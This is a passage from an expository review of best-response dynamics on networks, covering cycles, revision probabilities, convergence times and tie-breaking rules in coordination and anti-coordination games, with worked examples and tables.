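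Their own paper puts a single nonconformist in a network of agents with ordinary thresholds. If none of the nonconformist's neighbours are linked to each other, only cycle lengths of 1, 2 and 4 can occur, even if the nonconformist follows a rule such as playing A when exactly two neighbours do. If some of its neighbours are linked and it plays A when fewer than a certain number of its neighbours do, lengths of 5, 6 and 10 are also possible. With no restrictions on the network or the nonconformist's rule, any cycle length can occur.

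A mixed population can still have a resting state. Cao and colleagues prove that one exists if no conformist is linked to a nonconformist, since the network then splits into separate parts, each with its own potential. A resting state also exists when the types are linked, provided each conformist has enough conformist neighbours to meet its threshold for A whatever the nonconformists do. If all the conformists are held at A while the nonconformists revise one at a time, the nonconformists reach a state where none of them gains by switching, because their links to each other are symmetric. The conformists have no reason to leave A either, so the whole network is at rest.

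There is less theory about mixed populations than about uniform ones. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) observes that results on threshold models with nonconformists covered only fully connected groups and networks that redraw each agent's neighbours at every step.

### One-way links

An agent may copy someone who does not copy them back. In a ring of three, agent 1 copies agent 3, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. If they start at A B B and all revise at once, the A moves from agent 1 to agent 2 to agent 3 and back to agent 1. This cycle has length three, and a ring of 50 agents starting with a single A would have a cycle of length 50. The two-step argument fails here because copying runs only one way, so the pairs can no longer be counted from either end.

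When the same three agents revise one at a time, whether the process stops depends on the order. In the order 1, 2, 3, agent 1 copies agent 3's B, and everyone is immediately at B. If the order 3, 2, 1 is repeated forever, the network never settles, because it is at B A B after every odd-numbered round and A B A after every even-numbered one.

Coordinating agents who revise in a random order always come to rest, even without a potential. In a coordination game, one agent's switch to A never makes A less attractive to the others. Suppose the discontented B-players switch to A one at a time until none are left, and then the discontented A-players switch to B one at a time until none are left. The second round of switches only makes B more attractive, so every B-player stays content. The process is then at rest, after at most two switches per agent. From any state, a random order has some chance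 of producing this sequence next, so over an unlimited number of draws the process reaches a resting state with probability 1.

It is harder to determine where the process comes to rest. In *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021) study networks with one-way links of differing weights, where an outside influence can shift the agents' thresholds over time. They give necessary and sufficient conditions on the network for the agents to end up in agreement whatever that influence does.

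One-way links can leave anti-coordinating agents with no resting state. If three agents in a ring each want to differ from the agent before it, at least one is always dissatisfied, because two actions cannot alternate around a ring of three.

### Playing order in games without a potential

In the ring of copying agents, the order in which agents revised determined whether the process stopped. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is typical of games in general. It studies games in which each player's payoff for every combination of actions is drawn independently at random, so the players' interests are unrelated and there is usually no potential. It compares a fixed order, in which players take turns in the same repeating sequence, with drawing the next player at random.

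As the number of players grows, the share of games in which the fixed order reaches a pure equilibrium goes to zero, whereas under the random order the share goes to one among games that have a pure equilibrium.

Their three-player example shows how a fixed order can keep the process cycling. Players 2 and 3 cycle through four states, much as the conformist and the nonconformist do, while player 1 never switches. In at least one of these states player 1 would prefer to switch, and doing so would let the process reach the equilibrium. But in the order 1, 2, 3, player 1 always moves just after player 3, in states where it has no reason to switch. A random order eventually gives player 1 a turn in a state where it would switch.

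With only two players, the order of moves makes no difference, since a player who moves twice in a row changes nothing the second time. The chance of reaching a pure equilibrium from a random start is then about √(π/m) if each player has m actions and m is large. With 100 actions each, that is 18%. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, find that the expected number of cycles, counting each equilibrium as a cycle, is about half the natural logarithm of the number of actions, or between three and four with 1,000 actions each. The length of the longest cycle grows with the square root of the number of actions. If the two players always receive the same payoff, which gives the game a potential, the only cycles are the equilibria, and a game with 1,000 actions each has about 500 of them on average.

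Best response can also fail to reach an equilibrium when agents revise in random order. Heinrich and colleagues mention that it is easy to construct games in which the process can enter a group of non-equilibrium states and never leave. This is an instance of Hart and Mas-Colell's result that no rule so simple works in every game. Such traps seem to be rare. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* calls a game connected if best-response switches can lead from every non-equilibrium state to every pure equilibrium. Among games with a pure equilibrium and very many actions, about 1.3% of three-player games and about 0.002% of four-player games are not connected. In a connected game, best response is certain to reach an equilibrium if agents sometimes skip a chance to revise.

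These findings should not be applied to agents who play one two-action game with all their neighbours. Network coordination games have no best-response cycles, which makes them unusual, since the share of games without such cycles goes to zero as games get larger. In these games the process stops under any order that keeps giving everyone a turn. The order affects only the path the process takes, where it stops and how long it takes to get there. Heinrich and colleagues cite work by Durand and Gaujal showing that, in games with a potential, a fixed order is on average faster than any other, the reverse of what one might expect from the random games.

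Games on networks can also lack a potential if each agent has its own arbitrary payoffs for every combination of its neighbours' actions. In such games, even checking whether a resting state exists can be impractical. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) cites a 2005 proof that this problem is NP-complete even if no agent has more than three neighbours or three actions.

### How long it can take

A potential guarantees that the process stops, but stopping may take a long time. The limit of 3L switches depends on all links having equal weight. If the weights differ, the potential can take many more values, and each switch may raise it only slightly.

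This need not be a serious problem for coordinating agents. For any positive weights, the two rounds of switches described above lead to a resting state with at most two switches per agent. Following these rounds is therefore one way to compute a resting state.

No such shortcut is known for anti-coordinating agents. Suppose an agent's payoff is the total weight of its links to neighbours playing the other action. The potential is then the total weight of all links between A-players and B-players. Finding a resting state means dividing the agents into two groups so that moving any single agent would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. This problem, called local Max-Cut, is complete for PLS (polynomial local search), the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, where it is quick to check for an improvement and make it. A fast method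 for one PLS-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

Researchers still use local Max-Cut to show that other games are hard. *Compensation Design* (2026) does so for one of its games, constructed so that each pure equilibrium corresponds to a locally best division of a network. Nobody has found a fast method for PLS-complete problems or proved that none exists. A proof that none exists would also show that P is different from NP, which was still an open question in late 2026.

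Hoefer and Suri note that, if every link can have its own game, there are networks and starting states from which every sequence of improving switches is exponentially long, whatever order the agents move in. But this requires enormous link weights. If the weights are whole numbers, each switch raises the potential by at least 1, so there can be no more switches than the sum of the weights. Thirty links of weight 1 allow at most 30 switches, while thirty links with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on could allow over a billion. People probably don't weigh their acquaintances so unequally, so the result is a better guide to the theoretical worst case than to how long real groups take.

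Adam and colleagues show that counting the resting states of a coordination game is #P-complete even with equal links, which puts it among the hardest counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. They also find that there is no useful general estimate of the number. Depending on the thresholds, a ring of 30 agents can have as few as 2 resting states or at least 1,024. It is also NP-complete to decide whether a given state could have followed from some other state under simultaneous revision.

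With a continuous range of actions, agents may approach equilibrium without ever reaching it. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) studies agents who choose how much to contribute to something their neighbours also benefit from, such as heating a flat in a shared building. Each agent's best response is 1 minus δ times the sum of its neighbours' contributions, or zero if that is negative. Here δ, between 0 and 1, measures how well a neighbour's contribution substitutes for one's own. One randomly drawn agent revises at each step. The game is equivalent to one with a potential.

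Near a stable equilibrium, the speed of convergence depends on the lowest eigenvalue of the network formed by the agents who contribute something. On a ring of four, this eigenvalue is −2. Suppose two opposite agents contribute slightly too much and the other two too little by the same amount. The errors of any agent's two neighbours then add up to −2 times its own error, so when an agent revises, its new error is 2δ times its old one. If δ is just below one half, the errors shrink very slowly.

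Misiak and Dziubiński show that, with N agents and a lowest eigenvalue of λ, each step eventually multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 1 − (1 + δλ)/N. For the ring of four, reducing the distance a hundredfold takes about 22 revisions per agent when δ = 0.4 and about 230 when δ = 0.49. When δ is one half or more, an equilibrium in which all four contribute is no longer stable.

The eigenvalues of the whole network do not determine the speed of the process. A star with one centre and four outer agents has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four plus an isolated agent, but in simulations near δ = 0.5 the ring was much slower. The star's centre stops contributing once δ exceeds 0.25, and the four outer agents, who have no links to each other, then contribute 1 each.

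The longest delays in their simulations often came from agents who started contributing late. Part of the network would settle while a neighbouring agent contributed nothing. Just as the process was about to converge, that agent's best response would rise above zero and it would begin to contribute. Its neighbours would then cut back, and the network would start moving towards a different equilibrium, sometimes more than once.

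## The revision probability

Some models fall between revision by one agent and revision by everyone, with only some agents revising in each step. The revision probability p sets how many revise on average, and authors define it in two ways. In the textbook chapter *The nxn game on a random network*, every agent gets a chance to revise with probability p in each step, and all who get one revise simultaneously. The chapter's agents imitate, but the definition also works for best response. In the snowdrift model of Sysi-Aho and colleagues, only discontented agents can switch, and each does so with probability p.

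If tied agents keep their current action, both definitions describe the same process. A discontented agent switches whenever it gets a chance to revise, which happens with probability p. An agent with nothing better to switch to keeps its action whether or not it gets a chance. With other treatments of ties, the definitions describe different processes. If tied agents flip a coin, for example, a tied agent switches with probability p/2 under the textbook's definition but never switches under Sysi-Aho and colleagues' definition.

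Setting p = 1/N in a network of N agents gives one revision per step on average, but several agents can still revise at once. In a large network, nobody revises in about 37% of steps, exactly one agent does in another 37%, and two or more do in the remaining 26%. Simultaneous revisions matter only if the agents are neighbours, because otherwise neither agent's switch affects the other's payoff. When an agent with eight neighbours revises, the chance that at least one of them is revising too is 57% at p = 0.1, 8% at p = 0.01 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. As p shrinks, the process therefore approaches one-at-a-time revision with many idle steps in between.

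The value of p also depends on how long a step is. For someone who reconsiders about once a month, p is roughly 1/30 if a step lasts a day and a little under a quarter if it lasts a week. A sensible step length is the time people take to notice that a neighbour has switched, since until then they are responding to the neighbour's old action.

### Why any p between 0 and 1 is enough

The path of four agents alternates forever at p = 1 but eventually comes to rest at p = 0.999. Any finite network also eventually comes to rest at p = 0.999 if, from every state, some sequence of single improving switches leads to a resting state. This includes every finite network in which all agents coordinate or all anti-coordinate.

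Suppose D agents are discontented and one of them is next in such a sequence. The probability that this agent switches and the other D − 1 do not is

p(1 − p)^(D − 1)

which is above zero unless p is 0 or 1. A sequence of K switches therefore takes place with probability at least [p(1 − p)^(N − 1)]^K. With equal links K need not exceed three times the number of links, so in every stretch of that many steps the process has at least some fixed chance of reaching a resting state, whatever state it is in. The probability that it fails in one stretch after another shrinks to zero. Once it succeeds, it stays at rest.

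Hoefer and Suri give this argument and warn that the waiting times it implies are usually extremely long. With 1,000 discontented agents and p = 0.1, the chance that only the right one switches in a given step is about 2 in 10⁴⁷. Real networks can also settle through steps in which many agents switch, so they do not depend on such an unlikely event. The argument rules out endless cycling but cannot be used to estimate how long the process takes.

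*Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) uses the same reasoning for coordinating agents who revise one at a time in random order. The proof assumes that each agent's chance of being next to revise never falls below some fixed positive number. A similar condition is needed if p varies over time. If p started at one half and halved at every step, each agent would get only one chance to revise on average, and agents could stop revising while some were still discontented.

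If there is no resting state, the agents never settle, whatever p is. For example, a conformist linked to a nonconformist will keep switching. Three agents who copy one another around a one-way ring cycle forever when all revise at once, but they end up in agreement at any p between 0 and 1.

### Two agents

A high or low p can delay settling. Suppose two linked agents earn 1 each if they match and nothing if they don't, and one plays A while the other plays B, so both are discontented. They settle when exactly one of them switches, which has probability 2p(1 − p) at each step, because they still don't match if both switch or neither does. The expected wait is therefore 1/(2p(1 − p)) steps. Together they make 2p revisions per step on average, so they make 1/(1 − p) revisions on average by the time they settle.

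| p | Chance of settling in a step | Expected steps | Expected revisions by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 50.5 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50.5 | 100 |

The pair waits equally long at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99. At 0.01, almost every step is idle, and the first revision nearly always ends the wait. At 0.99, the agents swap actions about 50 times before one of them happens not to revise. For two agents, p = 1/2 minimizes the waiting time, but a lower p is always better if the aim is to limit the effort spent on revisions.

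### Why p should fall as the degree rises

An agent with many neighbours is more likely to switch at the same time as one of them. *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (Penna and Viennot, 2016) works out how low the revision probability p has to be to make up for this. In its main case, each link pays 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, so agents follow the majority of their neighbours and stay put in a tie. The potential is minus the number of conflicting links, which are links between agents with different actions. The number of conflicting links can rise when several agents switch together, but it still falls on average if p is low enough.

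Suppose D agents are discontented. More than half of a discontented agent's links are conflicting. If it switches alone, these links become matching and its other links become conflicting, so the total number of conflicting links falls by at least 1. Each of the D agents switches with probability p, so if their switches did not interfere with one another, the total would fall by at least pD on average.

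Switches interfere only on links between two discontented agents, and only if both switch, which has probability p². If such a link was conflicting, it still is afterwards, although the calculation so far has counted it as resolved twice, once for each agent. This calls for a correction of 2p² per link. If the link was matching, it stays matching, although the calculation has counted it as becoming conflicting twice, so here the interference helps. With M conflicting links between discontented agents, this gives

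expected fall ≥ pD − 2p²M

Let Δ be the highest degree in the network. Each discontented agent is on at most Δ of the M links, and each link has two ends, so 2M is at most ΔD. Therefore

expected fall ≥ pD(1 − pΔ)

which is positive whenever p is below 1/Δ. For the mismatched pair, D is 2 and Δ is 1, and the formula gives 2p(1 − p), exactly the chance of settling.

Until the process comes to rest, at least one agent is discontented, so the number of conflicting links falls by at least p(1 − pΔ) per step on average. If C links conflict at the start, the expected time to reach a resting state is at most C/[p(1 − pΔ)]. This bound is smallest at p = 1/(2Δ), where it equals 4ΔC.

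A wrap-around grid of 10,000 agents with eight neighbours each has 40,000 links, about 20,000 of which conflict if agents start with random actions. At p = 1/16, the expected time is at most 640,000 steps. An average of 625 agents revise in each step, so 640,000 steps contain about 400 million revisions. If one randomly drawn agent revised per step instead, the same reasoning would give a limit of 200 million steps, which is far more steps but half as many revisions. Both limits allow for only one agent being discontented at any moment, so most runs should finish far sooner.

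### What agents need to know to choose p

To keep p below 1/Δ, somebody has to know the highest degree in the network, which an ordinary best responder does not need to know. Penna and Viennot show that an agent needs less information if it bases its revision probability on the highest degree among its neighbours, or even on its own degree k alone, for example by using 1/(4k).

If agents set their revision probabilities using only their own degrees, the probabilities differ, and the correction for a conflicting link between two discontented agents is twice the product of their probabilities. Suppose we assign the whole correction to the agent with the higher probability, r. If that agent has k links, it is assigned at most 2r² for each, or 2r²k in total. Its own revision lowers the expected number of conflicting links by r, which is more than 2r²k as long as r is below 1/(2k), so the number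 of conflicting links still falls on average. In a star with 1,000 outer agents, the centre would revise with probability 1/4,000 and the outer agents with probability 1/4. If everyone had to use the same p, the outer agents would also have to revise less than once in a thousand steps for the guarantee to hold.

Agents can do better if they know which of their neighbours want to switch. In another version, discontented agents announce that they would like to switch. Each of them counts d, the number of its discontented neighbours who play the other action, and switches with a probability such as 1/(4(d + 1)). The expected time is then at most 8C steps, whatever the degrees. On the grid of 10,000 agents, that is 160,000 steps. But whether a neighbour is discontented depends on that neighbour's own neighbours, so an agent needs either information from two links away or honest announcements.

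Penna and Viennot construct a network where this information makes a large difference. Its n agents form a tightly connected group followed by a chain of paths, and each has roughly √n neighbours. The switches spread along the paths so that at most two agents are discontented at once. An agent with p near 1/√n waits about √n steps for each chance to switch, even though no neighbour would interfere. The process takes on the order of n^(3/2) steps, compared with n if agents adapt to their discontented neighbours. With 10,000 agents, ignoring constant factors, that is a million steps instead of ten thousand.

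The guarantee extends to networks where each link has its own game, provided each game has a potential. The limit on p then uses a total for each agent, the sum of the highest potentials its links can have, and the largest such total replaces the highest degree. One application is an opinion game in which an agent has a private belief between 0 and 1 but must declare 0 or 1. It loses the square of the gap between its belief and its declaration, plus 1 for each neighbour who declares the opposite. Penna and Viennot treat the belief as an extra neighbour who never switches. With p proportional to 1/Δ, the expected time is then at most proportional to NΔ². The bound on the expected time becomes enormous for networks with very unequal link weights, as expected, because these games include local Max-Cut.

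### Two groups that keep swapping

If p stays fixed while the degrees grow, the wait can become impractically long. Penna and Viennot's example is the complete bipartite graph, which has two groups of n agents each, with every agent linked to everyone in the other group and nobody in its own. An example would be buyers and sellers who choose between two marketplaces and care only about where the other side goes.

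Let p be 0.5, and suppose two thirds of the left group play A while two thirds of the right group play B. Everyone on the left sees a majority for B, so the A-players there are discontented. On average, half of them switch, which is a third of the group, so two thirds of the left group now play B. Likewise, two thirds of the right group now play A. The majorities have swapped, and they swap back in the next step.

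For other values of p, the majority that reproduces itself is 1/(2 − p) of each group. At p = 1, the majority is the whole group, and the two groups swap actions forever. As p approaches zero, it approaches one half.

Chance deviations from this pattern tend to die out. If 70% of the left group play A instead of two thirds, then on average 35% still play A after the next step and the majority for B is 65%, so a deviation of 3.3 percentage points has shrunk to 1.7 in the other direction. The swapping ends only if a random fluctuation of at least 16.7 points stops one group's majority from switching. With 100 agents in each group, the majority's standard deviation is about 4.7 points, so this fluctuation is about 3.5 standard deviations. With 1,000 agents in each group, it is about 11.

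Penna and Viennot prove that, for any fixed p above zero, the expected wait from such a starting point grows exponentially with the number of agents. With p = 0.5 and 10,000 agents in each group, their estimate of the chance of leaving the pattern implies an expected wait of more than 70 billion steps.

They also let p fall as the groups grow, and the wait is still exponential if p is at least 1/n^c for some c below one third. Since every agent has n neighbours, the fast result applies when p is below 1/n. Penna and Viennot leave open the range between 1/n and 1/n^(1/3), which is one in a million to one in a hundred when each group has a million agents. They also ask whether 1/Δ is essentially the dividing line, meaning that for any p that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/Δ^0.9, some network takes longer than polynomial time.

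For the two groups, a rough calculation puts the dividing line at a p of about 1/√n, which is inside the gap. When p is small, the majority that reproduces itself is only about p/4 above one half, while the random fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), whatever p is. The fluctuations are therefore too small to disturb the swapping if p is well above 1/√n. If p is well below it, one group's majority soon changes before the other's does, so both groups have the same majority and everyone joins it. With a million agents in each group, the change should come at a p of roughly one in a thousand. If so, p does not have to be as low as 1/Δ on this network, although it might on another.

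### Grids and random networks

Many networks settle quickly at much higher values of p. Hoefer and Suri prove that, when everyone revises at once in a dense random network with a clear initial majority, a single step brings all but a vanishing share of the agents to the majority action, provided matching gives the same payoff on both actions. Almost everyone's neighbours are a fair sample of the population, so nearly all agents see the same majority and move towards it together.

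Anti-coordination is difficult when everyone sees the same majority, because everyone then tries to leave it. Hoefer and Suri simulated random networks of 1,000 agents in which each discontented agent switched with probability 0.27. On sparser networks, this took fewer steps than letting one agent switch at a time. As they made the networks denser, the waiting time abruptly began to grow exponentially. They call this an "oscillation barrier" and leave its exact location open.

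The two swapping groups suggest an explanation. Suppose all agents are linked to one another and each wants to be in the minority. If a share x > 1/2 of them play A, all the A-players are discontented and a fraction p of them switch. The other side then has a majority of the same size if x = 1/(2 − p), the same value as before, which is about 58% at p = 0.27. In a dense random network, agents see nearly the same share as they would if everyone were linked, so they can fall into nearly the same cycle.

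Hoefer and Suri also designed a rule under which p depends on how much an agent stands to gain. For a discontented agent, p is the gain from switching divided by the payoff after switching, and then by a constant, which was 1.1 in their simulations. An agent that could earn 6 instead of 4 would switch with probability (2/6)/1.1, or about 30%. With suitably rescaled payoffs, this rule reaches a resting state in polynomial expected time on any network where all links have the same two-action game.

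In coordination games on dense networks of 1,000 agents, the rule took a few steps, compared with about 500 when only the agent with the most to gain switched in each step. It did less well in anti-coordination games, where agents divide almost evenly between the two actions, so the gains from switching are small and agents rarely switch. On many of the denser networks, the rule was slower than one-at-a-time revision.

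Grids also have a value of p above which anti-coordinating agents no longer settle in a reasonable time. Regnault, Schabanel and Thierry (2007), in *Progresses in the Analysis of Stochastic 2D Cellular Automata*, simulated 2,500 agents on a square grid with wrapped edges. Each revising agent takes the action that is in the minority among itself and its neighbours. Because it counts itself, it switches when its neighbours are evenly divided, so the tie rule differs from the one in Penna and Viennot's model.

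When every agent revised at once (p = 1), large regions of the grid flashed back and forth between the two actions. With a revision probability p of up to about 0.83 for four neighbours, or about 0.57 for eight, checkerboards or stripes formed and spread over the whole grid. At higher values, the grid stayed disordered for as long as the simulations ran. It would still come to rest eventually at any p below 1, but this takes longer above these thresholds.

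The drop from 0.83 to 0.57 fits the idea that agents with more neighbours should revise less often. But both values are far above 1/Δ, which is 0.25 for four neighbours and 0.125 for eight. Any p below 1/Δ is safe for Penna and Viennot's agents on any network, but the grid results suggest that this limit can be much lower than necessary.

### Whether p changes the outcome

In a small network, p can affect which resting state the process reaches. Take the path of four agents with a threshold of one third, starting from A B B B. The probability that everyone ends up at A depends on p as follows:

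| p | Probability of ending at all A |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 84% |
| 0.99 | 98% |
| 1 | Never settles |

When p is high, agents 1 and 2 usually switch together at first, and the path soon starts alternating between A B A B and B A B A. This continues until an agent misses a turn. If an A-player misses its turn while the others switch, it ends up next to another A-player. These two keep each other at A, and everyone else ends up at A too. If a B-player misses its turn instead, the alternation usually resumes within a few steps. An A-player eventually misses its turn, so A nearly always wins.

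Simulations of large networks have shown no such effect. Sysi-Aho and colleagues ran their snowdrift game on a grid of 10,000 agents with p set to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For each of the two payoff settings they tried, the share of cooperators settled at about the same level whatever p was, and they concluded that p affects only how long it takes to get there.

However, their runs did not test simultaneous revision. In each round, the program updated the agents one at a time in random order, even at p = 1, so agents responded to switches made earlier in the same round. Lowering p only made discontented agents skip more of their turns, which gives little reason to expect a different outcome. Sysi-Aho and colleagues discuss simultaneous revision only in a footnote, where they write that p would matter more in that case, that p = 1 could make the level of cooperation oscillate, and that a small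 enough p should damp the oscillations.

Roca and colleagues nevertheless describe these runs as simultaneous, and say the revision probability is meant to stop the population from alternating between full cooperation and full defection. Their own simulations did use simultaneous revision, with p = 0.1, and reproduced Sysi-Aho and colleagues' results. This is better evidence than the original runs, since the two groups got the same levels of cooperation with different updating schemes.

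Roca and colleagues also repeated their simulations on a grid with eight neighbours per agent, once with p = 0.01 and once with one randomly chosen agent revising at a time. They started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and covered all four kinds of game. The results were virtually identical to those with p = 0.1.

These checks cover simultaneous revision only at p = 0.1 and below, and 0.1 is less than 1/Δ on this grid. They also compare only the share of cooperators, which can stay the same even if different agents cooperate or agents never stop switching. For example, in a large, fully connected population playing a snowdrift game with a threshold of one half and p = 0.1, the share of cooperators can keep alternating between about 47% and 53%. It would still average 50% over time, the same as under one-at-a-time revision.

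## Tie-breaking rules

An agent is tied when A and B would give it the same payoff. This happens when the number of its neighbours playing A equals its threshold times its degree, so an agent can be tied only if that product is a whole number. With eight neighbours, ties are possible at thresholds of 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 7/8, and the steps in cooperation in Sysi-Aho and colleagues' snowdrift simulations appeared at these values. At a threshold of 0.37, an agent can be tied only if its number of neighbours is a multiple of 100. Xia and colleagues ran their main simulations at thresholds of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.49 on networks of 30 agents, so their tie rule was never used.

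Southwell and Cannings (2013) leave ties out of *Best Response Games on Regular Graphs* because only rare payoffs produce them and a tiny change in the payoffs removes them. But modellers like to use round payoffs, and those are the ones that produce ties. If matching pays the same on both actions, the threshold is one half, and every agent with an even number of neighbours can be tied. When agents start with random actions, half of them are tied on a ring, 38% on a grid with four neighbours each and 27% on a grid with eight. Even among agents with 100 neighbours, 8% are tied. Equal payoffs may also be realistic, as in choosing which side of the road to drive on, where neither side is better.

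### The rules in use

Most of the models described so far let a tied agent keep its current action, while others have it toss a coin. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, give the usual argument for each rule. Switching often has a cost that the payoffs leave out, which favours keeping the current action. The argument for the coin toss is that a tied agent has no reason not to switch.

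Morris's rule always breaks ties in favour of the same action. In *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata*, Gärtner and Zehmakan (2017) call majority rule with this tie-break the biased majority model. Ties can also go to the action the agent privately favoured at the start, as in *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics in Preferential Attachment Trees* by Bahrani, Immorlica and colleagues (2020).

Much of the evidence on tie rules comes from physics. In the Ising model of a magnet, each spin points up or down, and two neighbouring spins have less energy if they point the same way. At zero temperature, a spin flips if flipping lowers the energy and never flips if flipping raises it. This rule is best response in a game where matching a neighbour gives the same payoff whichever action the two share. A tie occurs when a flip would leave the energy unchanged.

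Physicists describe the tie rule by the probability that a tied spin flips. According to *Inflow versus outflow zero-temperature dynamics in one dimension*, the two most common versions of the model set it to 1/2 (a coin toss) and 1 (always switch). Setting it to 0 means that a tied agent keeps its current action. Krupa and Sznajd-Weron (2008), in *Updating schemes in zero-temperature single-spin flip dynamics*, suggest that the probability should be low for people, because a single dissenter greatly weakens the pressure to conform.

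### A ring under each rule

Suppose agents on a ring earn the same for matching on A as on B, and one randomly drawn agent revises at a time. An agent whose two neighbours play the same action copies them, and an agent whose neighbours differ faces a tie. In a ring of eight playing A A A B B B B B, the four agents at the edges of the two blocks face ties.

If tied agents keep their actions, the only agents in this ring who switch are isolated ones, who differ from both neighbours. Once an isolated agent switches, it belongs to a block of at least three agents with the same action. Members of such a block always have a neighbour who agrees with them, so nobody switches twice. Any pattern in which every block has at least two agents is a resting state.

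*Jamming and metastability in one dimension* (Krapivsky and Luck, 2022) shows that the number of these patterns grows by a factor of about 1.62 with each added agent. A ring of 30 has about 1.9 million. At any threshold between 0 and 1 other than one half, the only resting states are those in which all agents play A or all play B. Xia and colleagues note that the number of resting states can change greatly when the threshold times the most common degree is a whole number, because tied agents can then rest at either action. A line of 50 agents has about 15.6 billion resting states at a threshold of one half, but only two at other thresholds. In an anti-coordination game on the same line, the number rises from about 1.2 million at a threshold of 0.37 to the same 15.6 billion at one half.

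Krapivsky and Luck also explain how much disagreement remains. Each switch by an isolated agent turns two adjacent mismatched links into matching ones. This is like dropping dominoes at random onto a row of squares until no two adjacent squares are free, a problem that Flory solved long ago. If each link starts out mismatched with probability x, the final share of mismatched links is

x · e^(−2x)

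With random starting actions, x is 1/2 and 18.4% of links are mismatched at the end, so the average block has between five and six agents. Only about 16% of agents ever switch. A random start leaves the largest share of mismatched links. If the agents start by alternating between A and B, every link is mismatched at first, but only 13.5% are at the end.

If tied agents toss a coin, the boundaries between blocks move at random. An agent inside a block never switches, so new blocks cannot form. When two boundaries meet, the block between them disappears, and eventually everyone agrees. On a ring, this rule amounts to the voter model, so an action's chance of taking over equals its initial share. Simulations in *Relaxation under outflow dynamics with random sequential updating* confirm this probability.

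Agents can take a very long time to agree. Suppose j of N agents form a single block of A-players. In each step, the block grows by one with probability 1/N and shrinks by one with the same probability. This holds even for a lone A-player, because that player always switches when drawn, while each of the two tied neighbours switches half the time when drawn. The block takes j(N − j) such changes on average to disappear or fill the ring, which is j(N − j)/2 revisions per agent. In the ring of eight, that is 7.5 revisions each. With 500 A-players in a ring of 1,000, it is 125,000, or more than 340 years for agents who reconsider once a day.

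If ties go to A, any adjacent pair of A-players spreads to the whole ring. Each member of the pair has an A-playing neighbour and stays at A, while a B-player next to the pair is indifferent and switches at its next revision. A lone A-player switches to B if it revises before either neighbour, which happens with probability 1/3. Otherwise, a neighbour switches to A first and the resulting pair spreads.

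For a ring of 1,000 that starts with one block of 500 A-players and one of 500 B-players, the rules compare as follows:

| What a tied agent does | Final state | Average revisions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its action | The two blocks remain | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | All A or all B, equally likely | 125,000 |
| Always switches | All A or all B, equally likely | About 63,000 |
| Plays A | All A | About 250 |

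*Inflow versus outflow zero-temperature dynamics in one dimension* treats any switching probability above zero as equivalent to a coin toss in the long run. The final state is the same, but if tied agents switch only 1% of the time, the 1,000 agents need about six million revisions each to reach it, so over any realistic period they would look like agents who keep their actions when tied.

The always-switch rule can prevent agreement when many agents revise together. If the two middle agents in A A B B both switch, the result is A B A B, with three mismatched links instead of one. In Krupa and Sznajd-Weron's simulations, tied agents who switched with probability 0.6 took much longer to agree once more than about 70% of the ring revised at the same time. With probability 0.8, the delays began at about 45%. They also cite an earlier finding that, when tied agents always switch, the ring never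 reaches agreement if more than 41% revise together. For probabilities below one half, the share revising together did not affect the time to agreement.

### Replacing a tie rule with a slightly different game

Some tie rules have the same effect as a small change in the game that makes ties impossible. Suppose an agent in a coordination game is tied when exactly t of its neighbours play A. If it always plays A in a tie, it behaves as if its threshold were t − 1/2. Its other choices stay the same because no whole number lies between t − 1/2 and t. In an anti-coordination game, the same rule is equivalent to a threshold of t + 1/2. If each agent instead breaks ties in favour of the action it privately prefers, the threshold falls for some agents and rises for others.

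The tiny payoff changes that Southwell and Cannings have in mind can have large effects. If everyone on the ring of 30 comes to prefer A very slightly, the number of resting states falls from 1.9 million to two. If some people slightly prefer A and others B, the ring can remain divided, because two adjacent A-players who both prefer A will never switch, and neither will two adjacent B-players who both prefer B.

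Keeping one's action is equivalent to giving oneself a small weight. Suppose the agent adds 1 to its count of A-players if it plays A itself, and uses t + 1/2 as its threshold:

| Neighbours playing A | Count if the agent plays A | Count if the agent plays B | Choice at threshold t + 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t − 1 | t | t − 1 | B |
| t | t + 1 | t | Keeps its action |
| t + 1 | t + 2 | t + 1 | A |

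The weight can be arbitrarily small, as long as half of it is added to the threshold. In an anti-coordination game, the agent subtracts the weight instead.

The two-step cycle theorem for simultaneous revision allows any thresholds and lets agents count themselves, so it holds under both rules. It also covers the always-switch rule, because that rule corresponds to a small negative weight on oneself in a coordination game. For example, if four agents on a ring play A A B B and all revise at once, all four are tied. Nothing changes if tied agents keep their actions, all four play A if ties go to A, and the ring alternates forever between A A B B and B B A A if tied agents always switch.

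A coin toss has no such equivalent, because an agent can make different choices in identical situations. A coin toss can also move agents out of a resting state. Economists call an equilibrium strict if every agent would lose by switching. The row of four playing A A B B is at rest but not strict, because its two middle agents are tied. If the second agent's coin comes up B and the first agent revises next, the first agent also switches to B, because its only neighbour now plays B. The row is then at B B B B, a strict equilibrium that no coin toss can disturb.

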